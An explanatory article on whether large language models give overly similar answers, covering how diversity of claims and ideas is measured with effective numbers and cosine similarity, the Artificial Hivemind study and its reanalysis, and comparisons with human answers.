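# Ontological and epistemological homogeneity in large language models trained on shared data

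## What does it mean for language models to be homogeneous about knowledge and reality?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people ask them about medicine, history, farming, religion and how to word a message to a friend. A few companies build the models that most people use, train them on overlapping collections of text and tune them toward similar behaviour. Some researchers worry that the models' answers are therefore too similar, and that people who rely on them will end up with fewer explanations of the world and a narrower idea of what it contains.

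Homogeneity, in this debate, means that answers resemble one another more than the question requires. "What is the capital of France?" has one right answer, and *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) counts any departure from it as an error, so ten models that all answer "Paris" are not homogeneous in this sense. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) describes two kinds of question that allow varied answers. Some leave something unstated, such as "Recommend me a good book." Others are clear but have many valid answers, such as a request for a proof that there are infinitely many primes. A model that always returns the same correct proof is homogeneous even though it makes no mistake.

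### Where a range of answers comes from

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, developers have a network predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous amount of text. The network's internal numbers, called weights, start out more or less arbitrary, so its early guesses are largely random. The training procedure then repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights until the predictions improve. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". "Right", "around" and "back" can all finish the sentence, so the model ends up with a probability for each.

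The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence gives an unusually full account of the process in *K2-Horizon* (2026). The largest of the team's six models was first trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. The pretraining data included about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, meaning text produced by a program for training. The model was then trained on a further 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, with the same prediction task.

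Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers supply example answers, or have people or programs score the model's own attempts, and adjust the weights to make good answers more likely. The K2 Team trained a separate version of its flagship model for each of five domains, including search, tool use and scientific reasoning, and used an automatic verifier to score the outcomes. It then combined the weights of the five versions into one model and finished with a round of training on demonstrations. Scoring of this kind does not by itself reward a model more for giving a different good answer than for repeating the first.

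When someone types a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. A program draws one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Asked the same question a hundred times, a model might give one explanation sixty times, another thirty times, and unusual answers the other ten. Homogeneity is a property of this distribution of answers, so a single answer reveals very little about it.

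The variety of a model's output also depends on how tokens are drawn. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it returns the same text each time a prompt is repeated. Ancestral sampling draws each token with the probability the model assigns it. Much of the folk advice on getting more variety relies on a setting called temperature. The program divides the model's raw scores by the temperature T before converting them into probabilities, so values above 1 flatten the distribution and raise the chance of drawing unlikely tokens.

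Raising a model's sampling temperature diversifies its ideas less than one might hope. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), raising it from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the number of categories covered by 990 generated ideas from 22 to 23, while the same number of human ideas covered 28. At 2.0, the output was often too garbled to sort. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) reports that the comparison model's stories at temperature 1.2 were far less varied than those of a model trained for diversity at 0.8. This is probably partly because temperature acts on tokens. Making "drought" and "dry spell" more equally likely changes the wording but not the idea. The setting is also becoming harder to use. The reasoning model gpt-5.6-sol has no temperature parameter, and Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn developers that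 setting one can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5.

### Values, knowledge and reality

Suppose the grain has failed in a river valley, and a hundred residents each ask a chatbot, "Why did the harvest fail?"

The answers might differ in the values they express. Some might add that the town's drinking water should come first next year, and others that the farmers have the older claim. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar observe that most research on diversity in AI has looked at this kind of difference, namely which groups' opinions and interests a model represents.

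The answers might also differ in the knowledge they offer. One might give drought as the cause, another exhausted soil, and a third a policy that pushed every farm to plant the same seed. They might also differ in what they treat as evidence. One might rely on rainfall records, and another on the testimony of elders that the floods have come late ever since loggers cleared the hills. Epistemology is the theory of knowledge and its justification, and epistemic diversity is the range of claims, explanations and ways of reasoning that a model or a group of models offers on a question. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) defines epistemic diversity more narrowly, as the diversity of claims about the world in a set of outputs. This is easier to count, but it would include the elders' account of the late floods as just another claim, without recording the different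 standard of evidence behind it.

Fair treatment of groups does not guarantee a wide range of knowledge. Kirsten and colleagues imagine three groups that each hold several pieces of knowledge, and a system that passes on one piece from each. The system represents every group but omits most of what they know. Some of that knowledge may be beyond any model's reach. *Generative AI has access to a small slice of human knowledge*, an essay on what training text leaves out, points to oral traditions, embodied practice and languages with little written material online. Resampling a model cannot recover knowledge that nobody wrote down.

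Finally, the answers might differ in ontology, meaning their assumptions about what exists, where one thing ends and another begins, and what is possible. One answer might treat the river as a resource, measured in cubic metres and shared out. Another might treat it as a being that can withhold its water and to which the people of the valley owe something. Someone who sees the river as a being can seriously ask what the valley did to it, a question that doesn't arise if the river is a resource. Haghighi, Yu and colleagues (2025) distinguish values, epistemology and ontology in this way, using the question of what counts as part of a tree as their example.

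These kinds of narrowness can occur separately. The hundred answers could name twenty causes and all treat the river as a water supply. An answer could also accept the elders' account of when the floods came without accepting that the river is a being. Narrow ontology is probably the hardest of the three to notice. Someone who hears only about drought can still think to ask about pests, but when every answer shares an assumption, readers have no other answer to compare it with. Narrow ontology is also the hardest to call a loss, because many people believe that a river is not a being, and to them an answer that leaves the idea out is correct.

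### One model, several models, a population

Homogeneity can mean that one model's repeated answers are similar, that different models give similar answers, or that the people who use them hold similar views. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), the best-known study of the subject, measured the first two, but neither measurement establishes whether users' views become more alike.

Suppose three models are asked why a valley's harvest failed. If model A always answers drought, model B soil and model C seed policy, each model is repetitive, but together they offer three explanations. If each model's answers instead vary among all three causes, a user who switches models gets no new explanations. Even in the first case, people in the valley could have access to all three models and still hear only about drought, because everybody uses A.

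Writing experiments show that the rated creativity of individual stories can rise while the diversity of the whole set falls. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) recounts that writers who received ideas from a language model produced stories that readers rated as more creative, but the stories were also more similar to one another.

Dhingra distinguishes two kinds of variety. Different users can get different explanations, or a single answer can list several. Current models tend to do the latter. If all hundred people in the valley receive the same paragraph naming drought, soil and seed policy, the answers are identical, but each reader has still seen three causes. Whether that counts as homogeneous depends on whether one compares whole answers or the claims inside them.

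### The effective number

Measuring any of this takes a number. The obvious one is a count of the different answers, but a count gives an explanation that turns up once in a thousand tries the same weight as one that turns up nine hundred times. Wright and colleagues use a measure from ecology, where it describes how many species a habitat effectively holds. Sort the answers into groups with the same meaning, write p for the share of each group, and compute

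D = exp(−Σ p ln p)

The sum inside the brackets is the entropy of the distribution, a standard measure of how unpredictable the next answer is. The result, called Hill-Shannon diversity or the effective number, is how many equally common answers would be as diverse as the observed mix.

If 80 percent of the valley's answers blame drought, 10 percent blame the soil and 10 percent blame the seed policy, the drought term is 0.8 × ln 0.8, or about −0.179. The other two terms are each 0.1 × ln 0.1, or about −0.230. The three terms sum to about −0.639. Reversing the sign and taking the exponential gives exp(0.639), or about 1.9, so the three answers are about as diverse as two equally common ones.

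| Shares of the answers | Answers that occur | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1.0 |
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 3 | 1.1 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 3 | 1.9 |
| 50%, 50% | 2 | 2.0 |
| one third each | 3 | 3.0 |

When K answers are equally common, the entropy is ln K and exp(ln K) is K. Wright and colleagues prefer this effective scale to raw entropy because it is measured in numbers of answers. Entropies are awkward to compare, since going from 2 equally common answers to 4 adds 0.69, and so does going from 50 to 100. On the effective scale, a model that scores 20 is twice as diverse as one that scores 10.

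The same calculation can give different scores for a single model, a set of models and the population that uses them. Models A, B and C each give one fixed explanation, so each scores 1 alone, and together they score 3 when pooled in equal parts. If 90 percent of the valley uses A and 5 percent uses each of the others, the mix of explanations that reaches the population scores about 1.5.

The measure depends on how the answers are sorted and how many are collected. The valley's answers may score 5 when sorted by cause but only 1 when sorted by the idea of a river they express. As more answers are collected, a narrow model soon stops producing new claims, while a varied one continues to produce rare ones, so comparing them on equal numbers of prompts understates the difference between them. Wright and colleagues correct for this by using the claims that appear only once or twice to estimate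 how much of each model's repertoire a sample has captured, then trimming the samples to equal completeness.

Even a well-measured score of 1.9 can be judged high or low only by comparison with something else, such as what people write in reply to the same question or what a web search returns. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) makes the same point about similarity measures in general, arguing that "a similarity threshold without a null distribution is not a measurement". Here, a null distribution is the similarity one would expect if nothing were wrong.

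### The argument for concern, link by link

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, present the risk as a loop in which skewed training data shapes the models, the models shape how people write and think, and the result flows back into public discourse. Broken into steps, the argument runs:

1. Developers use much of the same data and similar methods of tuning.
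2. Their models therefore give similar answers.
3. A very large number of people see those answers.
4. What those people believe, and what they can imagine, becomes narrower.
5. Text that they and the models produce becomes training data for later models.

Any of these can fail while the others hold, and the evidence for one is not evidence for the next.

Developers share the public web as a source of training data, but OpenAI also trains on material from its partners and users that a rival may not have. Shared data also doesn't produce narrow answers by itself. A model that predicted perfectly would reproduce all the variety in its data if it were sampled at its own probabilities. Sourati and colleagues argue that next-token prediction inherently favours common continuations, which therefore seems too strong as a claim about the training objective.

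Real models produce less varied text than they were trained on. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) had models from three open families continue snippets of their training data, then measured the variety of the continuations with an entropy-based effective number. For the OLMo family, the training text scored about 339, ancestral sampling 297 and greedy decoding 219. Pythia and GPT-Neo showed the same order, with ancestral sampling keeping about 92 percent of the original score. Some variety is therefore lost even without a restrictive decoding method, though much of the gap under greedy decoding comes from the method itself. The continuations were only two to four tokens long, so the study measured variety in phrasing, not variety in explanations of something like a failed harvest. Models can also be narrower than their data without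 all favouring the same answers. Kirsten and colleagues found that different models favoured different valid answers.

Millions of people consult language models every day, and as the forum post *What happens when everyone asks the same consultant?* points out, the same models are behind conversations that each feel individual. But this shared exposure need not lead people to the same views. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models writers who repeatedly adapt to an AI assistant. In this model, whether writers converge on one norm or each settle into their own style depends on whether the assistant is the same for everyone or personalized, and on whether their writing feeds back into the assistant.

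Concluding that similar answers from models lead people to think alike requires evidence about people. Someone in the valley who reads a chatbot's answer of "drought" can also talk to neighbours, read a newspaper, look at a dead field, and ask the chatbot for other possible explanations. Even careful measurements of model output cannot show how often people do these things.

Training models on model output could turn a one-time narrowing of knowledge into a spiral. Some researchers call this knowledge collapse, in which the range of knowledge a society uses shrinks over time because people access it through a narrow source. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) describes how even a group of models can degenerate if they train on their own collective output. Developers now train on generated text in bulk, and K2-Horizon's training data included 10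 trillion synthetic tokens. It is less certain whether this narrows or broadens what models know, because developers choose what to generate. OpenAI, for example, describes using synthetic data to supplement areas where existing data is sparse or imbalanced.

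## How alike are models' answers to open questions?

Researchers have measured the similarity of models' answers more closely than any other step in the argument for concern. For *Artificial Hivemind* (October 2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues wanted questions that people really ask, so they took 37,426 short English messages from WildChat, an archive of conversations between users and chatbots. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, pick out the messages that allow several valid answers, and named the resulting set of 26,070 open-ended queries Infinity-Chat.

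About 58 percent of the queries ask for creative writing, such as a joke about electric vehicles. Others are closer to questions of knowledge. Roughly 24 percent ask for an explanation of a concept and 23 percent call for analysis, for instance of how economic inequality shapes international relations. (One query can belong to several categories.)

Jiang and colleagues ran their measurements on 100 of the queries and had 86 people check whether they were open-ended. Majorities judged 89 of them open-ended, but people disagreed about how open they were. They chose "more than 20" in 35 percent of cases and "fewer than 3" in 19 percent when asked how many reasonable answers a query had. The number matters because a question with only two reasonable answers will produce repetition from anyone.

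The researchers then ran each query 50 times on each of more than 70 models, with temperature set to 1.0 and top-p to 0.9. The top-p setting restricts each draw to the most probable tokens that together hold 90 percent of the probability, which still leaves plenty of room for chance.

### Turning answers into similarity scores

Nobody can read millions of pairs of answers, so Jiang and colleagues used text embeddings. An embedding model converts a passage into a long list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Its training gives passages with related meanings arrows that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows, a and b, line up:

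cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The bottom is the product of the arrows' lengths, and dividing by it makes the score depend only on direction. For example, the arrows (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) are about 37 degrees apart and both have length 1, so their similarity is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0.

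For each model and query, Jiang and colleagues compared the fifty answers in all 1,225 possible pairs and averaged their similarity. The average exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases and 0.9 in 44 percent. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the two models compared. DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's qwen-max, which come from separate Chinese developers, averaged 0.82.

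Some answers matched word for word. For example, two of Alibaba's models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself" when asked for a motto for a self-help page. Models from different companies also overlapped, with DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o sharing whole phrases in their advertisements for an iPhone case. Answers varied only slightly more when queries were more open. Across 42 models, the average similarity was 0.800 on queries that at least one person thought had more than 20 reasonable answers, and 0.837 on the rest.

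### What people think of the alternatives

Jiang and colleagues also collected 31,250 human judgments. Twenty-five people rated each of 750 answers on a scale from 1 to 5, and twenty-five people compared the two answers in each of 500 pairs. The raters often disagreed, as one would expect on questions of taste, such as which of two jokes is better.

The researchers compared these judgments with three kinds of automatic score: the probability that a language model assigns to the answer, ratings from language models acting as judges, and scores from reward models, which developers train to predict human preferences and then use in post-training. All three tracked the average human rating less well when the answers were of similar quality or when the raters disagreed with one another. Jiang and colleagues worry that if people like two answers equally but the reward model scores one higher, training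 will favour that one for no good reason.

Some of the drop in correlation is probably statistical. When answers have nearly equal average ratings, there is little variation to predict, so even a good judge's scores would correlate less with people's ratings. When raters disagree, their average is also less certain. The result is a reason to distrust reward models when tastes differ, but it does not show that they score the most common answer higher.

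### How similar are two different ideas?

To judge whether 0.8 is high, Jiang and colleagues compared it with the similarity of randomly paired answers to different queries, which fell between 0.1 and 0.2. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford objected to this comparison in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, published in September 2026, because any two writers, human or machine, would score higher just by answering the same question. A random pair might consist of a blurb for an invented religion and a description of an Earth with twice the oxygen, which have no topic or vocabulary in common.

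The original team had privately shared the answers of 43 open-weight models (models whose developers publish the weights), which let the critics build a harder test.

1. They repeated the original comparison and got a median of about 0.11. A score of 0.8 is higher than 99.95 percent of such pairs.
2. They then looked for pairs that answer the same query with different ideas, such as one answer that compares time to a river and another that compares it to a thief. A clustering algorithm grouped the embeddings for 50 queries. Separately, the model Claude Fable 5 read 100 answers to each of 15 queries and sorted them by their core idea, without using embeddings at all.
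3. They measured the similarity of answers from different groups. If 0.8 were a sign that two answers express the same idea, few of these pairs should reach it.

Many of them did.

| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different queries | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same query, different ideas, sorted by Claude Fable 5 | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same query, different ideas, sorted by clustering | 0.72 | 32% |

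Most of the gap between 0.11 and 0.8 comes from things other than repeated ideas. Two answers to the same query share a topic, a language, a rough length and a chatbot's manner, which is enough to bring the typical pair to about 0.7. An average similarity of 0.71 between two different models is therefore about what one would expect if they never had an idea in common. The evidence for repetition within single models is stronger, since most of those averages were above 0.8.

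An effect remains. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2 percent of same-query pairs scored above 0.8 when they used min-p, a sampling method designed to increase variety. That is 1.9 times the share among pairs expressing different ideas when a clustering algorithm grouped the answers, and 3.1 times the share when Claude grouped them. The comparison is rough, because the 61.2 percent comes from pairs by the same model, whereas the critics drew their pairs from the pooled answers of 43 models. The 3.1 ratio is probably the better guide, because Claude sorted the answers by reading them, while the clustering algorithm used the same geometry that produced the scores.

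Both ratios could still understate the problem. The critics measured the similarity of different ideas using answers that models wrote, so if all models write in one style, some of the 0.7 already comes from that style. To check whether style alone raises the score, they compared answers to different queries. The median similarity was 0.111 for answers by the same model and 0.109 for answers by different models, so a shared style adds almost nothing when the topics differ. Only human answers could show whether it adds something when the topic is the same.

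The reanalysis also casts doubt on cosine similarity itself. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a random pair of answers that share an idea scores higher than a random pair that do not only about 73 percent of the time, where chance would give 50 percent. The typical score for different ideas also varied from 0.33 on one query to 0.81 on another, so no single threshold can work for all queries. They write that a result above some threshold is "a claim about geometry, not about ideas" until someone checks the measure against human judgments.

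One of the original measurements doesn't use thresholds. For each query, Jiang and colleagues pooled the 1,250 answers of 25 models, took the 50 that were most similar to one another and counted how many models had written them. If each model had its own distinctive answers, all 50 would come from one model. The actual number was about 8. The critics calculated that 50 answers drawn at random from the pool would come from about 22 models, so the result is closer to what distinctive models would produce than to random mixing. Nobody knows what the number would be for 25 independent human writers.

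Newer models still produce high similarity scores. The critics asked 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, most of them newer than those in the original study, for metaphors on twelve topics. The average similarity within a model was 0.805. The critics reproduced the high scores without difficulty, but they dispute what such scores mean.

### Time as a river

The best-known figure in *Artificial Hivemind* is a map of 1,250 answers to a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, and plotted each answer as a dot along two of those directions. The dots seemed to form two groups, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver.

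A flat map of a space with hundreds of dimensions leaves out a great deal. In the data that the original team shared, two dimensions captured only 18 to 19 percent of the variation. The critics therefore set the map aside and had Claude Fable 5 read each answer and note what it compared time to. They did this for 750 new answers from their own 15 models, and for 2,150 answers from the 43 models in the shared data. (Those 43 are not the 25 models on the famous map.)

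"River" appeared in 80.5 percent of the new answers and 90.2 percent of the original team's. The weaver was much less common, appearing in 13.6 percent of the new answers, behind a sculptor and a pickpocket. Weaving of any kind appeared in only 3.3 percent of the original team's answers, where "thief" came second with 4.5 percent.

How varied does that make the answers? The new ones contain 1,229 comparisons, because some models offered a menu of metaphors and left the user to choose. Over all these comparisons the effective number is 6.23, which sounds fairly diverse. But 132 menus, from 5 of the 15 models, account for most of the variety. The other answers, apart from one that the labelling scheme could not place, each committed to a single metaphor:

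| Time is a... | Answers | Share (p) | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| river | 525 | 0.851 | 0.137 |
| pickpocket | 32 | 0.052 | 0.153 |
| weaver | 24 | 0.039 | 0.126 |
| sculptor | 22 | 0.036 | 0.119 |
| anything else | 14 | 0.023 | 0.086 |

The last column adds up to about 0.62, and exp(0.62) is about 1.86. Both numbers are correct, but someone whose chatbot settles on one metaphor will usually get the river. The older data show the same pattern. Their effective number is 7.11, but it falls to 2.05 without one model that answered with long brainstorming lists and supplied more than a third of the comparisons.

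The shares show a single dominant metaphor, although an effective number close to 2 might look like support for the two clusters. The initial description was therefore wrong about the weaver, but correcting it does not make the models look more original. If anything, the answers that commit to one metaphor are more concentrated than two equal clusters would be, and Schaeffer and colleagues say they do not dispute the concentration.

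The critics think the shape of the distribution matters for what can be done about the homogeneity. If models already produce other metaphors occasionally, a different prompt might bring out more of them, and rewording the prompts did raise the measured variety in the critics' own experiment. But they did not test whether each model produces rare metaphors. Much of the variety came from a few models that tend to write lists, so other models may have few rare metaphors for a new prompt to bring out.

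Time is also an extreme case. When the critics sorted 100 answers per topic using a simpler method, the most common idea accounted for 68 percent of the answers about time and about 72 percent of those about change, but only 23 percent for nature and 24 percent for food. Readers who know only the river example will therefore overestimate how repetitive models are on topics like nature and food.

People also compare time to a river, and have done so since at least Heraclitus. Jiang and colleagues call the metaphor Western-centric and fear that its dominance could crowd out other traditions' ways of thinking about time. They may be right, but a model that answers "river" eight times in ten could be using the metaphor more often than people do or just as often. To find out, one would have to ask a large number of people for a metaphor about time.

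### The revised version

A revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* dated 6 October 2026, shortly after the critique, makes more modest claims. It softens the wording the critics quoted, that the time metaphors "form just two primary clusters". It also describes the comparison with unrelated answers as only a reference for scale. This description is fair, because the comparison shows how far 0.8 is from the score for unrelated answers but can't establish that 0.8 is too high.

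The revision also tones down a conclusion about remedies. After min-p sampling failed to produce much variety, Jiang and colleagues had written that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level". The critics pointed out that the failure of one sampling method is weak evidence about other methods, and that the study had not tested any change to training. They also reanalysed the human evaluations that the inventors of min-p had collected, and found no sign that min-p increases variety.

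The revised version keeps the similarity figures of 79 percent of cases above 0.8 within models and 0.71 to 0.82 between models. How to interpret them is still disputed, and neither team has published a set of human answers to the Infinity-Chat queries for comparison.

### Comparisons with people

Such answers can be hard to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with three queries on a crowdsourcing site, but discarded the data because they suspected that a language model had written most of the submissions.

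*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) studies survey respondents who paste in a chatbot's answers, and includes an open question about how drone operators should handle people's data. The average similarity among language models' answers was 0.535, compared with 0.347 among people's. The model answers were more alike even though each typically covered more ideas, with four themes in 31 words, compared with one theme in 12 words for the typical human answer. Some of the extra similarity may come from longer answers that work through the same list. The model answers also gave less attention to some of people's priorities. For example, nearly 30 percent of people wanted their data deleted, but that request appeared in 11 percent of the model answers.

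*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compares short stories that people and ten models wrote from the same 44 prompts. The prompts and the human stories came from a Reddit forum where amateurs write fiction. The study kept only pairs of human stories posted within 15 minutes of each other, so that one writer had little time to borrow from the other. A judge saw one story as a reference and two others as candidates, and chose the candidate whose plot was closer to the reference.

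An automatic judge chose which of two stories, one by a person and one by a model, was closer to a reference story. When a person had written the reference, the judge chose the human story only 30.8 percent of the time. It would have done so about half the time if people's stories were as close to one another as they are to models' stories. When a model had written the reference, the judge chose the human story in only 9 to 17 percent of cases. Human judges gave similar results on a smaller sample. Given a model's story as the reference, they chose a different model's story over a human one 91 percent of the time. Thennal D K and Hatzel think the leading models converge on something like an average story, which resembles many human stories but lacks their variety.

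This is better evidence of homogeneity than the Infinity-Chat scores, because the people and the models had the same prompts and the result doesn't depend on a threshold. Its main weakness is that the human stories all had at least 100 upvotes. Readers of a fiction forum may well reward surprising plots, so these stories could be more varied than most people's would be.

*We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) compares people and models on standard creativity tests and reports that the models' answers vary much less than people's. The difference persists after adjusting for the structure of the answers and for similarity between related models. The measure is again distance between embeddings, but now with a human baseline.

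In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) compared models' answers without embeddings by asking for one-word replies, which are either the same or different. Parikh gave 105 models 96 short instructions, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Each model answered each instruction eight times. "Oak" made up 95 percent of the trees named. When told only to pick a word, any word, the models answered "serendipity" 46 percent of the time.

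Psychologists have long collected people's answers to similar questions, and Parikh matched 20 of the categories to their data. On average, the most common answer made up 69 percent of the models' answers and 36 percent of people's first responses. Only 31 percent of people named oak first. For the 14 categories with complete human data, Parikh also gave each model a single vote, so that repetition within a model would not distort the result. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for people.

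Parikh warns that this is "not a matched experiment". The people were listing as many examples as they could, and Parikh used the first one each person gave. They were also American undergraduates from around 2004, which probably understates human variety. However, the matched categories tend to have an obvious favourite, which makes the models' answers look more concentrated than they were across all 96 categories. People also have some reasons to agree that models lack, and in one category their answers were clearly more alike than the models'. Asked for a country, 66 percent of the students named their own, while the models named the United States twice in 820 answers and spread the rest across Japan, France, Canada and others.

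Even when models avoid the obvious answer, they tend to choose the same alternative. When they named a condiment other than ketchup, 91 percent of the answers were mustard. Someone who asks a second or third chatbot for a fresh suggestion may therefore gain less than they expect.

These comparisons use different tasks and measures, but in all of them the models' answers vary less as a group than people's do. The similarity in *Artificial Hivemind* is therefore unlikely to come entirely from a poor baseline, though how much of it would remain in a proper human comparison on the same queries is still unknown. Naming a tree or inventing a plot, unlike explaining why a harvest failed, doesn't require a view about what is true, so these results apply only by analogy to the range of knowledge that models offer.

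### Are models becoming more alike?

Comparing models by release date can show whether the similarity is a flaw of early models that fades in later ones. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) gave the 100 Infinity-Chat queries to 67 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They grouped the models by release date and, within each group, measured the cosine distance between answers from different providers' models. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity, so a smaller distance means more similar answers.

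The distance fell from about 0.34 among the earliest models to just above 0.32 among the latest. It fell much further, from about 0.50 to below 0.40, on a test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects such as a shoe. To check whether a few prolific companies were driving the result, the researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per company in each group, and the trend was downward every time.

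The change is very small on the Infinity-Chat queries, and the test with everyday objects has only ten prompts. Patel and colleagues also collected just one answer per model to each prompt. More importantly, a smaller distance between embeddings could mean that models have come to share ideas, or only that they now format their lists in the same way. The Stanford critics raised this problem, and the study doesn't measure differences in ideas separately, so its results fit either explanation.

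Parikh's exact matches do not have this problem, but they show a less consistent trend. Successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models moved closer to the common answers. Anthropic's Claude models did too until their fifth generation, when several moved away again. Claude Fable 5, for example, named gouda as its cheese in all eight runs, whereas most models say cheddar. When Parikh compared small models only with small ones and large models only with large ones, he found no clear trend across the six main families.

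## How much of what is known do models bring up, and whose knowledge is it?

Similarity scores compare answers with one another, so they do not measure how much of the available knowledge the answers contain. Measuring that requires either counting the claims models make, as Wright and colleagues did, or checking answers against lists of what the models could have said, as Kirsten and colleagues did.

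### Counting claims

Wright and colleagues posted their study in October 2025 and revised it in August 2026. They tested 27 models, released between November 2022 and August 2025, on 155 topics. About thirty of the topics were general, such as democracy or plastic waste. Most of the others were people and events from 12 countries, such as the Gwangju uprising in South Korea.

1. Each model responded to the same 200 prompts about every topic, such as a request for an essay. It did so once from memory and once with relevant web text added to the prompt, which made 1.7 million responses in all.
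2. Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, split the responses into separate claims, three sentences at a time. This produced 70 million claims.
3. A smaller model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, sorted the claims into groups. A claim joined a group only if it and some claim already there implied each other.
4. The researchers trimmed the samples to equal coverage and computed the effective number of claims for each model and topic.

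The third step avoids a weakness of embedding-based similarity, which can rate contradictory sentences as very similar. "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and its denial have a cosine similarity of 0.94, but the third step counts them as two claims because neither implies the other.

Coverage, in the fourth step, is the share of a model's future claims that would fall into groups the sample already contains. If a sample has n claims, f₁ groups with exactly one claim and f₂ groups with exactly two, the estimate is

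V = 1 − (f₁/n) × (n − 1)f₁ / ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂)

Suppose 100 claims from one model include 20 groups of one and 10 groups of two. Then V = 1 − 0.20 × 0.99 ≈ 0.80, so roughly one in five further claims would be new. If 100 claims from a second model include five groups of one and five of two, V is about 0.95, so the second sample is nearly complete. To compare the two fairly, one discards claims from the second sample at random until its coverage is also 0.80.

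The grouping is good but imperfect. An automatic judge, which Wright and colleagues had checked against human ratings, gave the groups 4.17 out of 5 for cohesion and estimated that about 14 percent of the ungrouped claims it examined belonged in a group. Each missed match makes one claim look like two. Web pages by many different writers may produce more missed matches than chatbot prose does, which would exaggerate the web's diversity relative to the chatbots' in the comparison below.

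### More than before, less than a web search

Diversity rose over the three years in the Llama, Gemma and OpenAI models, but not in Alibaba's Qwen models. The largest gains came with the most recent releases. GPT-5's effective number of claims was more than five times that of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released a year earlier.

For comparison, Wright and colleagues searched Google for the name of each topic and ran up to 40 of the top pages through the same procedure. The pages scored 3,110 on average and GPT-5, the best model, scored 2,621, so the search results were 18.7 percent more diverse. The true gap is probably larger, because the search samples often had lower coverage than any model's, and the researchers could not trim the models' samples far enough to match.

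GPT-5 was also far ahead of the rest. The typical model scored about 940 when answering from memory, less than a third of the search score. Retrieval, in which a program looks up documents and adds them to the prompt, raised the score by about 660.

The forty web pages and the two hundred chatbot responses contained similar amounts of text. The pages averaged 12,836 tokens, or about 510,000 in total, and the responses had at most 2,100 tokens each, or no more than 420,000 in total. No one would read that much about plastic waste; the scores describe what a large group of people could come across if each read a small part. Someone who opens one search result may well see less than someone who reads one chatbot answer.

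A false claim also adds as much to the diversity count as a true one. This makes it harder to interpret one of the study's more surprising results, that larger models are less diverse. Small models scored about 220 points higher than medium ones, and large models about 190 points lower. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorize more of their training text and so repeat it more uniformly. But small models also tend to make more factual mistakes, and because mistakes are varied, they could raise the score. The study can't separate the two explanations.

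### Checking answers against a list

Kirsten and colleagues measure coverage in a different sense, as the share of all valid answers to a question that a model gives. They call a model narrow when it gives fewer valid answers than a threshold, which depends on what the answers are for. For example, a class learning proof techniques needs more proofs than an engineer checking a fact. Invented answers don't count, and rare answers count as much as common ones.

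In one test, ten models attempted nine mathematical problems ten times each. Asked to prove that there are infinitely many primes, the models repeatedly gave Euclid's proof. Multiplying the primes in any finite list and adding one gives a number with a prime factor that is not on the list, so no finite list is complete. Mathematicians have published at least 200 proofs of this theorem, and Wikipedia alone lists 12. Some use quite different ideas. Euler's, for instance, uses an infinite sum, and students who see only Euclid's proof will not learn from it that calculus can reveal anything about whole numbers.

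Models from different companies sometimes gave different proofs. For Fermat's little theorem, another result about primes, two Gemini models consistently used induction, while two GPT models tended to derive it from Euler's theorem, which is more general.

In the second test, Kirsten and colleagues asked the models for an article, a short biography, a poem, a quotation, a story or just a name, each time for a well-known member of one of six professions. They ran every prompt 100 times on every model, which produced about 6,000 answers per profession, and compared the names with Wikipedia's lists.

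| Profession | People on the list | People named by all ten models | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman philosopher | 316 | 77 | 24% |
| Chemist | 670 | 153 | 23% |
| Computer scientist | 708 | 125 | 18% |
| Physicist | 1,077 | 70 | 6% |
| Poet | 2,499 | 147 | 6% |
| Composer | 4,983 | 121 | 2% |

Llama 4 wrote all 100 of its articles about a well-known physicist on Stephen Hawking.

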